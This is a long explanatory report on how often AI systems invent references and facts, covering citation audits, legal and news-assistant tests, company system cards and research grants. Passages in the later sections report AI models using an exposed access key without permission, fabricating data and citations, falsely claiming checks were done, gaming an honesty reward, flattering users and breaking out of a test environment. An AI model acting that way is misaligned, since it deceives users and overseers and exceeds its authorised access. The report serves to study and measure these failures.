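In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) checked individual references in their own field, computing education. The eight researchers work in New Zealand, the United States and Finland. They completed the study in 2026 for a conference in February 2027. They began with 113,588 references in 5,225 papers published from 2021 to April 2026.

Automatic matching and a first round of manual checks narrowed these to 464 suspicious references. In 225, the title belonged to a real paper but the authors did not match. The other 239 named a computing-education venue, but database searches did not find their titles. The researchers looked for each one online, and if one person could not find a reference, a second person checked it. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if it contained information they could show to be false.

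Only 30 references, in 14 papers, met this standard. Many of the others were to real papers but left out an author. One of the 30 was "Novice Programming Mistakes: A Large-Scale Replication Study", a non-existent paper credited to Andrew Luxton-Reilly, one of the eight researchers.

All 30 invented references appeared in papers from 2025 or 2026. At the field's Technical Symposium, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers contained at least one. One careless team could noticeably change numbers this small, since a single paper at another conference contained seven.

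Both groups of researchers agree that the problem is recent and growing, and that many references that look invented are not. They also regard their totals as minimums, and a comparison of their methods supports this. Of the 30 hallucinated references Denny and colleagues found, 17 combined a real title with false details, including at least one false author. Zhao and colleagues checked only titles, so they would have accepted these. They describe such cases as relatively minor, which is hard to reconcile with 17 out of 30, although Denny and colleagues were more likely to find them because they searched for mismatched authors.

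The computing-education study followed up unmatched titles only when the reference named a venue in that field, so it would have missed an invented article in a psychology journal. Dividing 30 by 113,588 therefore does not give a meaningful error rate.

Invented references also appear in papers at the conferences where researchers publish work on hallucination. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all the papers from three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 contained at least one invented reference, and half of those were from EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference in the study. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026), in *Phantom References*, estimate that about one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 had at least two invented references, counting those with seriously wrong author lists. Their software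 is free to use and checked one conference's papers for about four cents each, so checking references before publication can be inexpensive.

### Medical papers

Invented references matter in medicine partly because doctors use published research to decide on treatment. Topaz and colleagues audited about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and published the results in *The Lancet*. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

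Topaz and colleagues found the same upward trend as Zhao and colleagues, but at a much lower level. In each of the four collections that Zhao and colleagues studied, the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose by about 2 percentage points or more. Part of the gap may arise because Topaz and colleagues counted specific references that they judged to be fabricated, whereas Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess over past mistakes. The gap is too large for either figure to serve as the rate for medical papers, but the rise is well supported because the two teams found it using different methods.

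A hospital librarian told Retraction Watch, a website that reports on retracted research, that fake references in reputable journals were affecting the literature searches she does for clinical staff. Jung, Yoo and two colleagues (2026), in *Citation integrity in the AI era*, warn that fake references could distort estimates of risk and treatment recommendations. All four work at a South Korean hospital, one in its medical library and three in gastroenterology. Errors could plausibly reach patients in these ways, but counting fake references does not measure how often they do, or how often models give wrong answers to doctors or patients who consult them directly.

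### Why these shares are not error rates

Experiments from 2023 to 2025, which Zhao and colleagues review, found that between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references models produced were invented. In published papers, the share is below 2%. The figures are compatible because they have different denominators. The invented share of references in published papers depends on three things:

share invented = (share of references taken from models) × (share of those that are invented) × (share of the invented ones that authors miss)

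If authors take 10% of their references from models, 20% of these are invented, and authors miss 10% of the invented ones, then 0.2% of published references are invented. The rate is the same if authors take only 2% of their references from models but miss half of the invented ones. Counting invented references in published papers gives only this final rate, so it can't show how often authors take references from models, how often those references are invented, or how often authors miss the invented ones.

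The rise since 2024 therefore does not show that models have become less accurate. If authors use models for more of their references, the number of invented references can grow even while each new model makes fewer mistakes. Zhao and colleagues note that invented references kept increasing despite better reasoning models and wider use of retrieval. These improvements did not solve the problem in published papers, but they may still have had some effect.

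Usage logs would help to separate the three shares. Researchers could compare how many references people asked for, and what each model returned, with the references that authors later published. This is one practical argument for the data access that Strauss and colleagues propose.

Published errors also provide little evidence of their causes. An invented reference looks the same whether the model could not recall a real one or its training had rewarded guessing. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the steep rise in 2024 reflects the arrival of AI search and research assistants that gather references automatically. The timing is consistent with this, but testing the idea would require knowing which tools the papers' authors used.

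### Legal research tools in 2024

Researchers who test a product themselves know how many questions they asked and which product answered. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested legal research tools this way in *Hallucination-Free?*. Some suppliers had claimed that retrieval from their legal databases eliminated hallucinations or guaranteed "hallucination-free" citations. Five of the six researchers work at Stanford University and one at Yale, and their fields are law, computer science and linguistics.

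The team used 202 questions, most of which its members wrote or adapted. They publicly registered the list on 22 March 2024, before testing, so that they could not choose questions based on the results. Of the questions, 80 covered general legal research, 70 depended on a particular place or time, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. One of the 22 asked for a case establishing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached a solar panel.

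The researchers tested Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI in March and April 2024, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research in late May. The Westlaw tool appeared to use GPT-4. For comparison, they tested an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo without retrieval.

They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained false information or wrongly claimed that a source supported it, so their measure covers both factuality and faithfulness. In one case, Lexis+ AI applied a legal test for abortion restrictions that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. Legal experts marked the answers. When another expert independently marked 48 of them, the new marks matched the original ones 85% of the time.

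Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's tool on 33%. All three did better than GPT-4 Turbo. But Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a smaller set of documents, gave incomplete answers to 62% of the questions, compared with 25% for Westlaw's tool and 18% for Lexis+ AI. Among complete answers, the hallucination rate was about 45% for Ask Practical Law AI, 44% for Westlaw's tool and 21% for Lexis+ AI, so a lawyer can trust a complete answer from Lexis+ AI much more than one from Ask Practical Law AI.

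Access to the products was a problem. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and Practical Law, sold the Westlaw tool to law firms but did not generally offer it for research. In a response to an early version of the study, dated 24 May 2024 and carried in infoDOCKET's *AI on Trial* (2024), the company stressed its commitment to research. The Stanford team tested the Westlaw tool from 23 to 27 May.

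The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in April 2025, when its results were already about a year old. LLRX's commentary *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advised caution because the results seem to concern older versions of the products. That advice is sound, and the percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The study's broader conclusion, that retrieval reduces errors without eliminating them, has held up better. Fan and colleagues found the same with much newer models on a set of hard questions that included law. Errors also still reach the courts. Zhao and colleagues cite an April 2026 *New York Times* report that a leading law firm blamed AI hallucinations for mistakes in a filing.

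### Answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised a much larger test, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 questions to the free versions of four assistants. The questions, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", came from searches by real audiences. In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without being told which assistant had written them.

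Forty-five percent of answers had at least one *significant issue*, meaning a problem that could mislead the reader or otherwise seriously weaken the answer. The figure covers five criteria, including whether an answer gave enough context and separated opinion from fact, so it is not a hallucination rate. Problems with sources were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, and included giving no direct source.

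The table lists these problems separately. The last two columns are calculated from the EBU's published counts, and the quotation figures cover only answers that contained quotations.

| Assistant and model | Any significant issue | Sources | Facts | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (2.5 Flash) | 76% | 72% | 14% | 20% |
| Copilot (default model, not named) | 37% | 15% | 18% | 4% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 36% | 24% | 20% | 11% |
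| Perplexity (default model, not named) | 30% | 15% | 16% | 11% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the fewest answers with seriously wrong facts. Its weaknesses were sources and quotations. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented lines from a satirical radio programme as evidence. It linked to a video from another news organisation that contained none of the information in the answer.

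Results also varied by question. Excluding problems with sources, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused to answer only 0.5% of questions (17 of 3,113, including extra questions some broadcasters added), down from 3% in an earlier BBC study.

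In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. Easier questions may explain some of this improvement. The organisers had to choose the questions further in advance for the second round, so fewer were about fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly.

Broadcasters have a stake in the results because they want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. Hiding the assistants' names prevented favouritism between them, but it could not remove any general bias against AI answers. Each prompt also included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would add. The error rates therefore apply only to these 30 questions asked in this way.

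The study is stronger evidence that the problem is widespread, since significant issues appeared in every language and at every broadcaster. Separate BBC research suggests that errors could harm both people who trust AI summaries and the broadcasters being summarised. Just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, and 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors.

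By the time the EBU published its report in October 2025, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default. Testing each new model the same way would take hundreds of journalists. The EBU has asked the AI companies to publish their own results regularly, broken down by language and market.

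## How the AI companies organise and report the work

AI companies publish some of what they learn about their models' errors in system cards, launch announcements and incident reports. In documents from 2026, OpenAI counts mistakes in difficult ChatGPT conversations, while Anthropic treats factual errors as part of the wider question of whether its models are honest.

### Where the work sits

OpenAI tested its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models had reported a factual error. It removed identifying details first. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the test but does not name the team that ran it.

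OpenAI describes the training in broader terms. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The company later trained two cheaper models, Sol and Luna, with similar methods, and *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* lists factuality among the resulting improvements. Pretraining and reinforcement learning are stages of development, so these statements do not show which staff are responsible for factual accuracy.

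Data from a product can also make a model worse, because users can like an answer without knowing whether it is true. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model flattered users. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the company explained that it had given too much weight to immediate ratings, such as a thumbs-up.

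Anthropic names more of its teams. In its account of its voluntary commitments, it mentions a Safeguards team, which tests the company's policies with outside experts, and two research groups, the Frontier Red Team and Alignment Science. Its safety roadmap lists public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Factual accuracy has no heading of its own, but the alignment goal includes making models follow Anthropic's "constitution", a document that describes how they should behave.

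Honesty is part of that constitution. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic checks whether a model asserts only what it believes, expresses suitable uncertainty and avoids giving false impressions. The digest describes reducing hallucinations as a core aim of the model's training.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the teams closest to that training. Reinforcement learning uses *environments*, which are tasks with a method of scoring attempts. Each environment has an owner, and separate teams check its quality and monitor what models learn from it. The alignment training and reinforcement learning teams work together on improvements. The post names no team for factual accuracy, so responsibility for it appears to be spread across several groups at Anthropic.

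Research papers from other companies show that employees work on factual errors, but not how the companies divide responsibility for that work. Google researchers built FACTS and SimpleQA Verified, a team mostly from Meta trained a model with rewards for factual accuracy, and ByteDance researchers trained one to state its confidence. Interns did some of the work on Tencent's survey of hallucination and Microsoft Research's 2017 summarisation study, so these papers are especially weak evidence of a permanent team.

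### What OpenAI counts

The Astra card has two measures of factual error, the share of responses that contain any error and how often the model repeats the specific error a user had reported. OpenAI reports that Astra makes "substantially fewer" errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is much less likely to repeat the reported ones. The improvement is largest when the model has little time to reason. The rates appear only in a chart.

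OpenAI warns that these rates are much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations likely to produce errors. This choice may also favour the newer model. Suppose two models each make errors in 10% of all conversations, but mostly in different ones, and a test includes only conversations where the older model went wrong. If the older model repeats its mistake in 80% of them and the newer one errs in the usual 10%, the newer model looks eight times as reliable, though the two are equally accurate overall. The card refers to "prior models" without naming them, so readers cannot tell how much this affects the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol.

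A model could also make fewer errors by writing less, as some models in the training experiments did. The card's health results suggest that Astra did not do this, at least on medical questions. Its responses on HealthBench, OpenAI's public test of health answers, averaged 1,760 characters, compared with 1,764 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The card gives no abstention rate for the flagged conversations.

OpenAI bases its claims for its cheaper models on the same kind of test. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor, and that Luna, given more time to reason, matched GPT-5.6 Sol at about a hundredth of the cost. These results also come from OpenAI itself, and the selection of conversations could again favour the newer models. In October, OpenAI updated the system card for both models in *GPT-6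 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and again tested hallucination on cases flagged by users.

An earlier test used prompts meant to resemble ordinary ChatGPT use. It accompanied OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published in December 2025 for GPT-5.2. A model with access to the web marked the answers, and the news site Aigazine reported these results:

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error |
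|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Aigazine describes the improvement as roughly 30 to 40%, but its figures range from 21 to 47%. Wrong claims fell by 27% compared with GPT-5 and by 47% compared with GPT-5.1, which was less accurate than GPT-5. Responses with a major error fell by 21% and 34% respectively.

The two columns differ so much because a response contains many claims. If 0.8% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, a response with 20 claims has about a 15% chance of containing at least one error. Neither column is comparable with the Astra results, because one test imitates ordinary use and the other concentrates on known failures. Readers therefore cannot infer a trend from the two cards, even though the same company published both.

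### A free model that became less accurate

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-6 Luna that free ChatGPT users receive, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. In an addition to the system card, OpenAI disclosed that the new version had higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six of the company's measures. It still made fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. Infobae notes that OpenAI again showed the rates only in a chart.

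In the health results, which are available as numbers, average response length fell by about 12%, from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, and all the scores fell too.

| Test (0–100) | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

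Longer answers tend to score better on HealthBench because they have more chances to include what the markers look for. OpenAI corrects for this by taking points off answers longer than 2,000 characters and adding points to shorter ones. On HealthBench Professional, the deduction is 1.47 points for every extra 500 characters, according to the Astra card. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the correction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. If OpenAI corrected Luna's HealthBench scores the same way, shorter answers alone probably don't explain why they fell.

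The 3.05-point drop on MentalHealthBench is also unlikely to be due to chance. The standard error of the new version's score is about 0.97 points. If the old version's was similar, the drop is more than twice the standard error of the difference between the two scores.

OpenAI released the update anyway, so it was willing to accept more errors in exchange for a change in style. The update covers free users, logged-out users, and subscribers to the cheap Go plan. Plus and Pro subscribers get it only after they reach their GPT-6 limit. The chance of a false answer from ChatGPT can therefore depend on the month and on what the user pays.

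### What Anthropic counts

Anthropic's cards use sets of questions and record abstentions as well as errors. In April 2026, the company reported Mythos Preview's correct, incorrect and "unsure" answers on four tests. Three come from outside the company: SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and ECLeKTic, a Google benchmark that tests whether a model can use knowledge across languages. The fourth, 100Q-Hard, is Anthropic's own set of obscure questions. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Mythos Preview did better than any other Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. Anthropic also tested for "input hallucinations", which are hallucinations about the material given to the model.

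The separate counts are useful for comparing Mythos 5 with a later model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found that, on factual questions without access to documents, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. If the net score subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, as in the card for Opus 4.6, the extra correct answers roughly balanced the extra wrong ones. A user who trusts every answer would be worse off with Mythos 5.1, but one who checks every answer might prefer it.

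The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 more often followed instructions to assert claims that it knew were false but judged to do little harm. A test of knowledge would miss this failure. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. A factual test counts such a guess as correct if it is right, even though the model has misled the user about how much it knows.

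Anthropic has changed how it classifies these errors. In the Opus 4.6 card, it gave honesty its own chapter, with sections on factual questions, false premises and accuracy in several languages. In the summary of the Sonnet 5 card, it reports a marked improvement in hallucination as part of its alignment assessment. OpenAI, by contrast, covers hallucinations separately from alignment in the Astra card.

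New models in the Claude family are not always more accurate. The newsletter article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as more prone to hallucination than Fable 5. Opus 5's successor, Opus 5.5, came second on AA-Omniscience v1.1.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 opens with tests covering weapons, cyberattacks, harmful requests and the model's behaviour as an agent. In its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company highlights that the model is less likely to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed its instructions. Two outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, tested the model before release. These safety results don't show how often the model gets a date or a name wrong.

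### One pair of cards

The cards for Astra and Mythos 5.1 both report factual errors, but their results measure different things.

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | ChatGPT conversations in which users reported errors | Factual questions |
| Access to web search | Not stated in the text | None |
| What counts as a failure | Any error in a response, or a repeat of the reported error | An incorrect answer |
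| Abstentions | No separate rate in the text | Compared with Mythos 5 |
| Result | Substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol | Net score slightly below Mythos 5, within the margin of error |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's measures would give different figures for the same model. If a model writes a biography with 20 true statements and one false one, OpenAI's measure counts the whole response as a failure. If the same 21 facts were separate questions, the model would answer 95% of them correctly. A model that declined every question would have no errors on OpenAI's measure and a net score of 0 on Anthropic's.

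Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's test, because the conversations are private. They can download SimpleQA Verified and run it on any model they can use. Anthropic gives Mythos 5, without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks, only to partners, so most researchers cannot run even a public test on it. OpenAI's HealthBench is also public, and repeating it can be worthwhile, because the original results may be wrong. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench results because it had set up the original tests wrongly.

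Private tests also have advantages, because their questions are less likely to leak and OpenAI's come from real use. The company could keep the questions private and still publish exact rates, the number of conversations and the marking instructions.

In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi called OpenAI's card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's and proposed that all the companies run each other's tests. Reviewing the next card in *GPT-5.6*, thezvi again found that it left out much of what Anthropic reports. But a long card can contain weak evidence. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of an earlier Anthropic card, thezvi criticised the growing automation of the company's tests. The Amazon study of detectors showed that automated marking needs human checks.

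### Invented data and false reports

Some false statements are attempts to hide a failure. In September, OpenAI published six cases in which models hid mistakes or made up data (Constantin, 2026, *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes several of them.

In one case, a model had to answer routine questions about earnings in a California county. It found an exposed access key and used it without permission, but still could not find the figures. It then made them up and presented them as facts from a legitimate source. The answer was a hallucination in the ordinary sense, and using the key was a separate fault. Better recall or a working search might have prevented both.

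Another agent had to list lakes larger than 5 million square metres and cite a web page. Its list was correct, but it could not provide the citation, so it posted its answer online and cited that. A program that opens the cited page and checks whether it supports the answer, as the judge in HalluHard does, could accept this citation. The program also needs to check who wrote the page and when.

OpenAI's disclosure gives examples but no rates. The Astra card contains related tests, which the company classes under alignment. One counts false claims about coding work, such as reporting a check that was never done. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims four times as often as Astra. In another test, the model needs a search tool that is not working. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit that the tool was not working ten times as often as Astra. The card's text gives these ratios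 without the underlying rates, so a fourfold difference could mean 40% against 10% or 0.4% against 0.1%. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions that discourage it in its products.

### Staffing and release decisions in 2026

Anthropic said in its August post that it had moved roughly 150 product engineers to "security, reliability, and privacy". "Reliability" here probably refers to keeping computer systems running rather than to factual accuracy. All the results Anthropic lists are security measures, such as blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters and reducing the number of accounts with access to model weights.

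The move was also temporary. It began in early April, before Claude models gained access to other organisations' computers in incidents that Anthropic reported in July. Product teams stopped work on most new features, and some researchers left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. If the move had any effect on factual accuracy, it may have been to reduce it, by taking researchers away from the stages of training where many errors begin.

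Two other events in the post are more relevant. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview, partly because the model had learned to add more and more caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. A caveat on every answer does not help a reader decide which answers to doubt. The MIT team's confidence reward avoids this loophole, because a model loses points for stating the same doubt about every answer.

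Then, in April, the company stopped changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system that runs them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, including broken tasks and tasks that a model could cheat on. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automatic monitors. Repairing the faulty tasks could reduce false answers, because a task with no honest solution may reward a model for inventing one. Anthropic tested whether faulty training leads to harmful actions, rather than factual errors, by deliberately training a model on 80 faulty environments. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems.

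OpenAI's most prominent release decision also concerned behaviour. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. A model can exceed those limits without making a false statement, so the decision is not evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra hallucinated more than earlier models. OpenAI released the less accurate Luna a month later, which suggests that it accepts a moderate rise in factual errors but will hold back a model that takes unauthorised actions.

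### Whether companies publish less

Strauss and colleagues suggested that Google might be withholding research after its published output fell, but a count of papers cannot show why the output fell. Google's researchers still published two large factuality benchmarks in 2025, so any restriction has not ended the company's public work on the subject.

Recent documents from OpenAI and Anthropic show that companies can disclose more in one area while still disclosing little in another. OpenAI acknowledged in September that it had published reports of worrying behaviour less often than it wanted, and adopted a new procedure to speed them up. Anthropic described its own training mistakes in August, though no rule required it to. On factual errors, however, OpenAI's recent cards provide charts of private tests, which outside researchers cannot repeat or easily reuse.

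Companies that sell remedies publish some of the missing figures, though they have their own commercial interests. Vectara, which runs the leaderboard for summaries, sells search software, so it benefits when customers worry about unsupported answers. Sellers of legal research tools have the opposite incentive. Some advertised "hallucination-free" citations, but tests by Magesh and colleagues did not support that claim.

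## Who pays for the research

AI companies report some results of their work on factual errors but rarely its cost. Public agencies usually publish the recipient, subject and dates of a grant, and often the amount. The American grants described below range from about $100,000 to more than $3 million a year. Foundations, universities and technology companies also pay for research, but most of what they give appears only in the acknowledgements of papers, without amounts.

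### The problem behind the CEDAR project

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) funds research for the American intelligence agencies. One of its projects is CEDAR (Characterizing, Explaining, and Defending Against Risks for LLMs). Kathleen McKeown of Columbia University leads it with Dilek Hakkani-Tür and Heng Ji of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. (Heng Ji is not the Ji of the 2022 hallucination survey.) The team wants to reduce hallucinations without losing the conclusions that a text only implies (Adams, 2026, *CEDAR project aims to reduce LLM hallucinations*).

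That aim comes from IARPA, whose programme pays for CEDAR. In the programme's draft description, *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023), the agency noted that successful remedies tie a model's output to trusted text, for example by making the model quote a document. This stops many false statements, but it also blocks good inferences, because sound conclusions often don't appear in any document.

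IARPA wants software that keeps sound inferences from source documents in a summary but rejects invented claims. Suppose one report places a ship in Lisbon on Monday and another places it in Casablanca on Thursday. An analyst would want the summary to mention that the ship travelled south that week, even though neither report states this. If a model adds that the ship carried weapons, which is in neither report, it has made that up. A checker that accepts only what the documents state would reject both claims.

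The agency also invited work on measuring a model's confidence in ways users can understand, and on theory. One of its sample questions was whether hallucinations are inevitable, which Xu and colleagues tried to answer the following year.

### IARPA's conditions

BENGAL is a "super seedling", IARPA's term for a short programme of early research that may lead to a larger one. The draft divides it into two 12-month phases. Teams build a proof of concept in the first, and IARPA then decides which teams continue to the second. Teams have to deliver working software as well as reports, with early versions due in months 4, 7 and 10.

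Applicants had to propose their own tests, with numerical targets, and explain why the targets were hard to reach. The draft also ruled out methods that work on only one model, methods that need classified data, and small improvements to existing practice. A separate team checks the results, and IARPA's *BENGAL* page names Los Alamos National Laboratory as the tester.

These rules address a weakness of many published studies, in which the inventors of a method also choose the test data and labels. The Amazon researchers who built TRIVIA+ found that poor labels can make one of two roughly equal detectors look far better than the other. An outside tester that runs the software itself could catch such a mistake. The benefit to the public will depend on how much of the testing IARPA publishes.

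IARPA opened the competition for its BENGAL programme on 17 November 2023 with the official notice, *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) Targeted Super Seedling* (2023). It asked for three-page outlines by 5 December and, after two extensions, full proposals by 9 February 2024. Hansen (2024), in *IARPA Advances BENGAL Program*, reported from a conference that the agency had chosen the teams and that the two-year programme had begun that year. IARPA's own page and Adams both give 2026 as the start. If the later date is right, more than two years passed between the call and the start of the research, during which companies released several generations of models.

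The programme's topics also changed, from four in the draft to three on IARPA's current page: hallucinations and inferences, the protection of sensitive information, and work with unreliable or poisoned sources. The fourth topic was bias, which is still in the programme's name, and IARPA's page gives no reason for the change. The five main recipients are Columbia, Carnegie Mellon University, IBM, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California. IARPA does not publish BENGAL's budget, and the figure would overstate its spending on hallucination because each team could choose among the topics.

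### CEDAR's methods and early claims

Much of the work at Illinois concerns a model's uncertainty. A model's *temperature* setting controls how random its choice of words is. The researchers study "consistency trajectories", which appear to record how far a model's answers agree with one another as the temperature changes. A model that has learned the name of Afonso II's mother should keep giving it at high temperatures, whereas one that got the name right by chance might give it at a low temperature and several wrong names at a higher one. Semantic entropy measured at a single temperature gives one number, but a trajectory shows how quickly the agreement breaks down.

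The team uses the shape of the trajectory to distinguish six cases: stable knowledge, lucky guesses, stable misinformation, fragile misinformation, uncertain but correct answers, and lack of knowledge. Hakkani-Tür told Adams that this works better than standard entropy-based methods, but the article gives no figures for the comparison.

She also said that no current method detects when a model is confidently wrong at every temperature, a case the article calls "fragile misinformation" (though "stable" would fit better). This is true of methods that compare a model's answers with each other, but Tan and colleagues detected many such errors using a second model.

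The Illinois group also works on conversations. According to Hakkani-Tür, models that write dialogue invent speakers' names and fill gaps with assumptions, and they do this more as the dialogue gets longer. Her group found that models are more likely to agree with an earlier statement if they are told a human made it. The researchers are therefore experimenting with presenting a conversation's statements as a plain list of facts, or attributing them to software agents instead of people. The finding fits the Tsinghua team's view that hallucination is partly a form of excessive compliance.

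Three other lines of work are at an earlier stage: managing how developers add new knowledge to a model, giving the model a memory that it actively maintains, and having the model simulate the likely outcomes of a decision before acting. All three could reduce errors, but they also show how quickly a grant for work on hallucination comes to fund general research on language models.

Neither IARPA's programme page nor the Illinois article gives the size of the CEDAR award. The 2021 summarisation study *Faithful or Extractive?* also acknowledged IARPA's support, so CEDAR is not the agency's first spending on the subject.

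### American grants with published amounts

The largest American award for which there is a figure is for work on medical chatbots. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) chose Vanderbilt University Medical Center to build V-CARES, a system that checks a chatbot's answers about health. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt receives award from ARPA-H to focus on improving mental health chatbots* (2024) puts the award at up to $7.3 million over two years.

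ARPA-H's *V-CARES* page describes a search for hallucinations, omissions, and answers that conflict with the user's values. The first uses are for major depression and generalised anxiety disorder. One reason for ARPA-H to pay for such tests is that it expects them to lower the risk of its own future investments in language models.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) gives smaller grants for longer periods. The most detailed, *Building Knowledgeable, Reliable, and Proactive Language Models for Accurate Health Information*, provides $600,000 to Yulia Tsvetkov at the University of Washington from September 2026 to August 2029. The project uses women's health as its test case. The researchers plan to collect medical evidence in English, Spanish and French, score each source for reliability, and then train models to write long answers without hallucinating, cite a source for each claim, decline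 to answer when confidence is low, and ask a question when the user's request is unclear. The grant's full title begins with "Collaborative Research", which NSF uses when several institutions hold linked awards, so the full cost is probably more than $600,000.

NSF also supports reliability research through its CAREER awards, five-year grants for early-career researchers. The University of Arkansas's *Computer Scientist Receives NSF CAREER Award to Support Research Into AI ‘Hallucinations’* (2025) announced $499,728 for Khoa Luu, who studies models that handle images as well as text. Washington State University's *Nghia Hoang receives NSF CAREER award for AI research* describes an award of about $600,000 to make the reliability of large models easier to assess.

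The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds Qingyu Chen's project at Yale University, *Addressing Factual Inaccuracy and Unfaithful Reasoning of Large Language Models*, which focuses on biomedicine and healthcare. The recorded amount of $375,964 covers only the 2024 fiscal year, while the project runs until July 2028.

The table gives a yearly average for each of these awards because readers can easily confuse a yearly amount with a total.

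| Recipient | Funder | Published amount | Period it covers | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt University Medical Center | ARPA-H | Up to $7.3 million | 2 years | Up to $3.65 million |
| Yale University | NIH | $375,964 | 1 year of a 4-year project | $375,964 |
| University of Washington | NSF | $600,000 | 3 years | $200,000 |
| Washington State University | NSF | $599,989 | 5 years | $120,000 |
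| University of Arkansas | NSF | $499,728 | 5 years | $100,000 |

Yale's published amount is the smallest of the five, but it is almost four times what Arkansas receives in an average year. If NIH pays the same sum each year, the Yale project will cost about $1.5 million.

An announced amount may also be more than the funder has committed so far. NSF's *CAREER* record for Luu showed $305,002 in June 2026, or 61% of the announced sum. For Hoang, whose five-year grant began that month, NSF's *CAREER* record shows $326,994 out of $599,989. NSF commits money for such grants in instalments, and later instalments depend on its future budgets.

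### Defence money and AI safety at large

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funds the *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (AIQ) programme, which looks for mathematical foundations for guaranteeing how a model will perform. Shafto, who manages the programme, argues in *Combining theory and benchmarks* that researchers test models almost entirely by experiment, which gives them essentially no way to guarantee or even predict how the models will perform once people use them.

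AIQ therefore seeks a maximum error rate that holds for the systems people use, because a guarantee of performance requires one. This is close to the reverse of Kalai and colleagues' minimum error rate.

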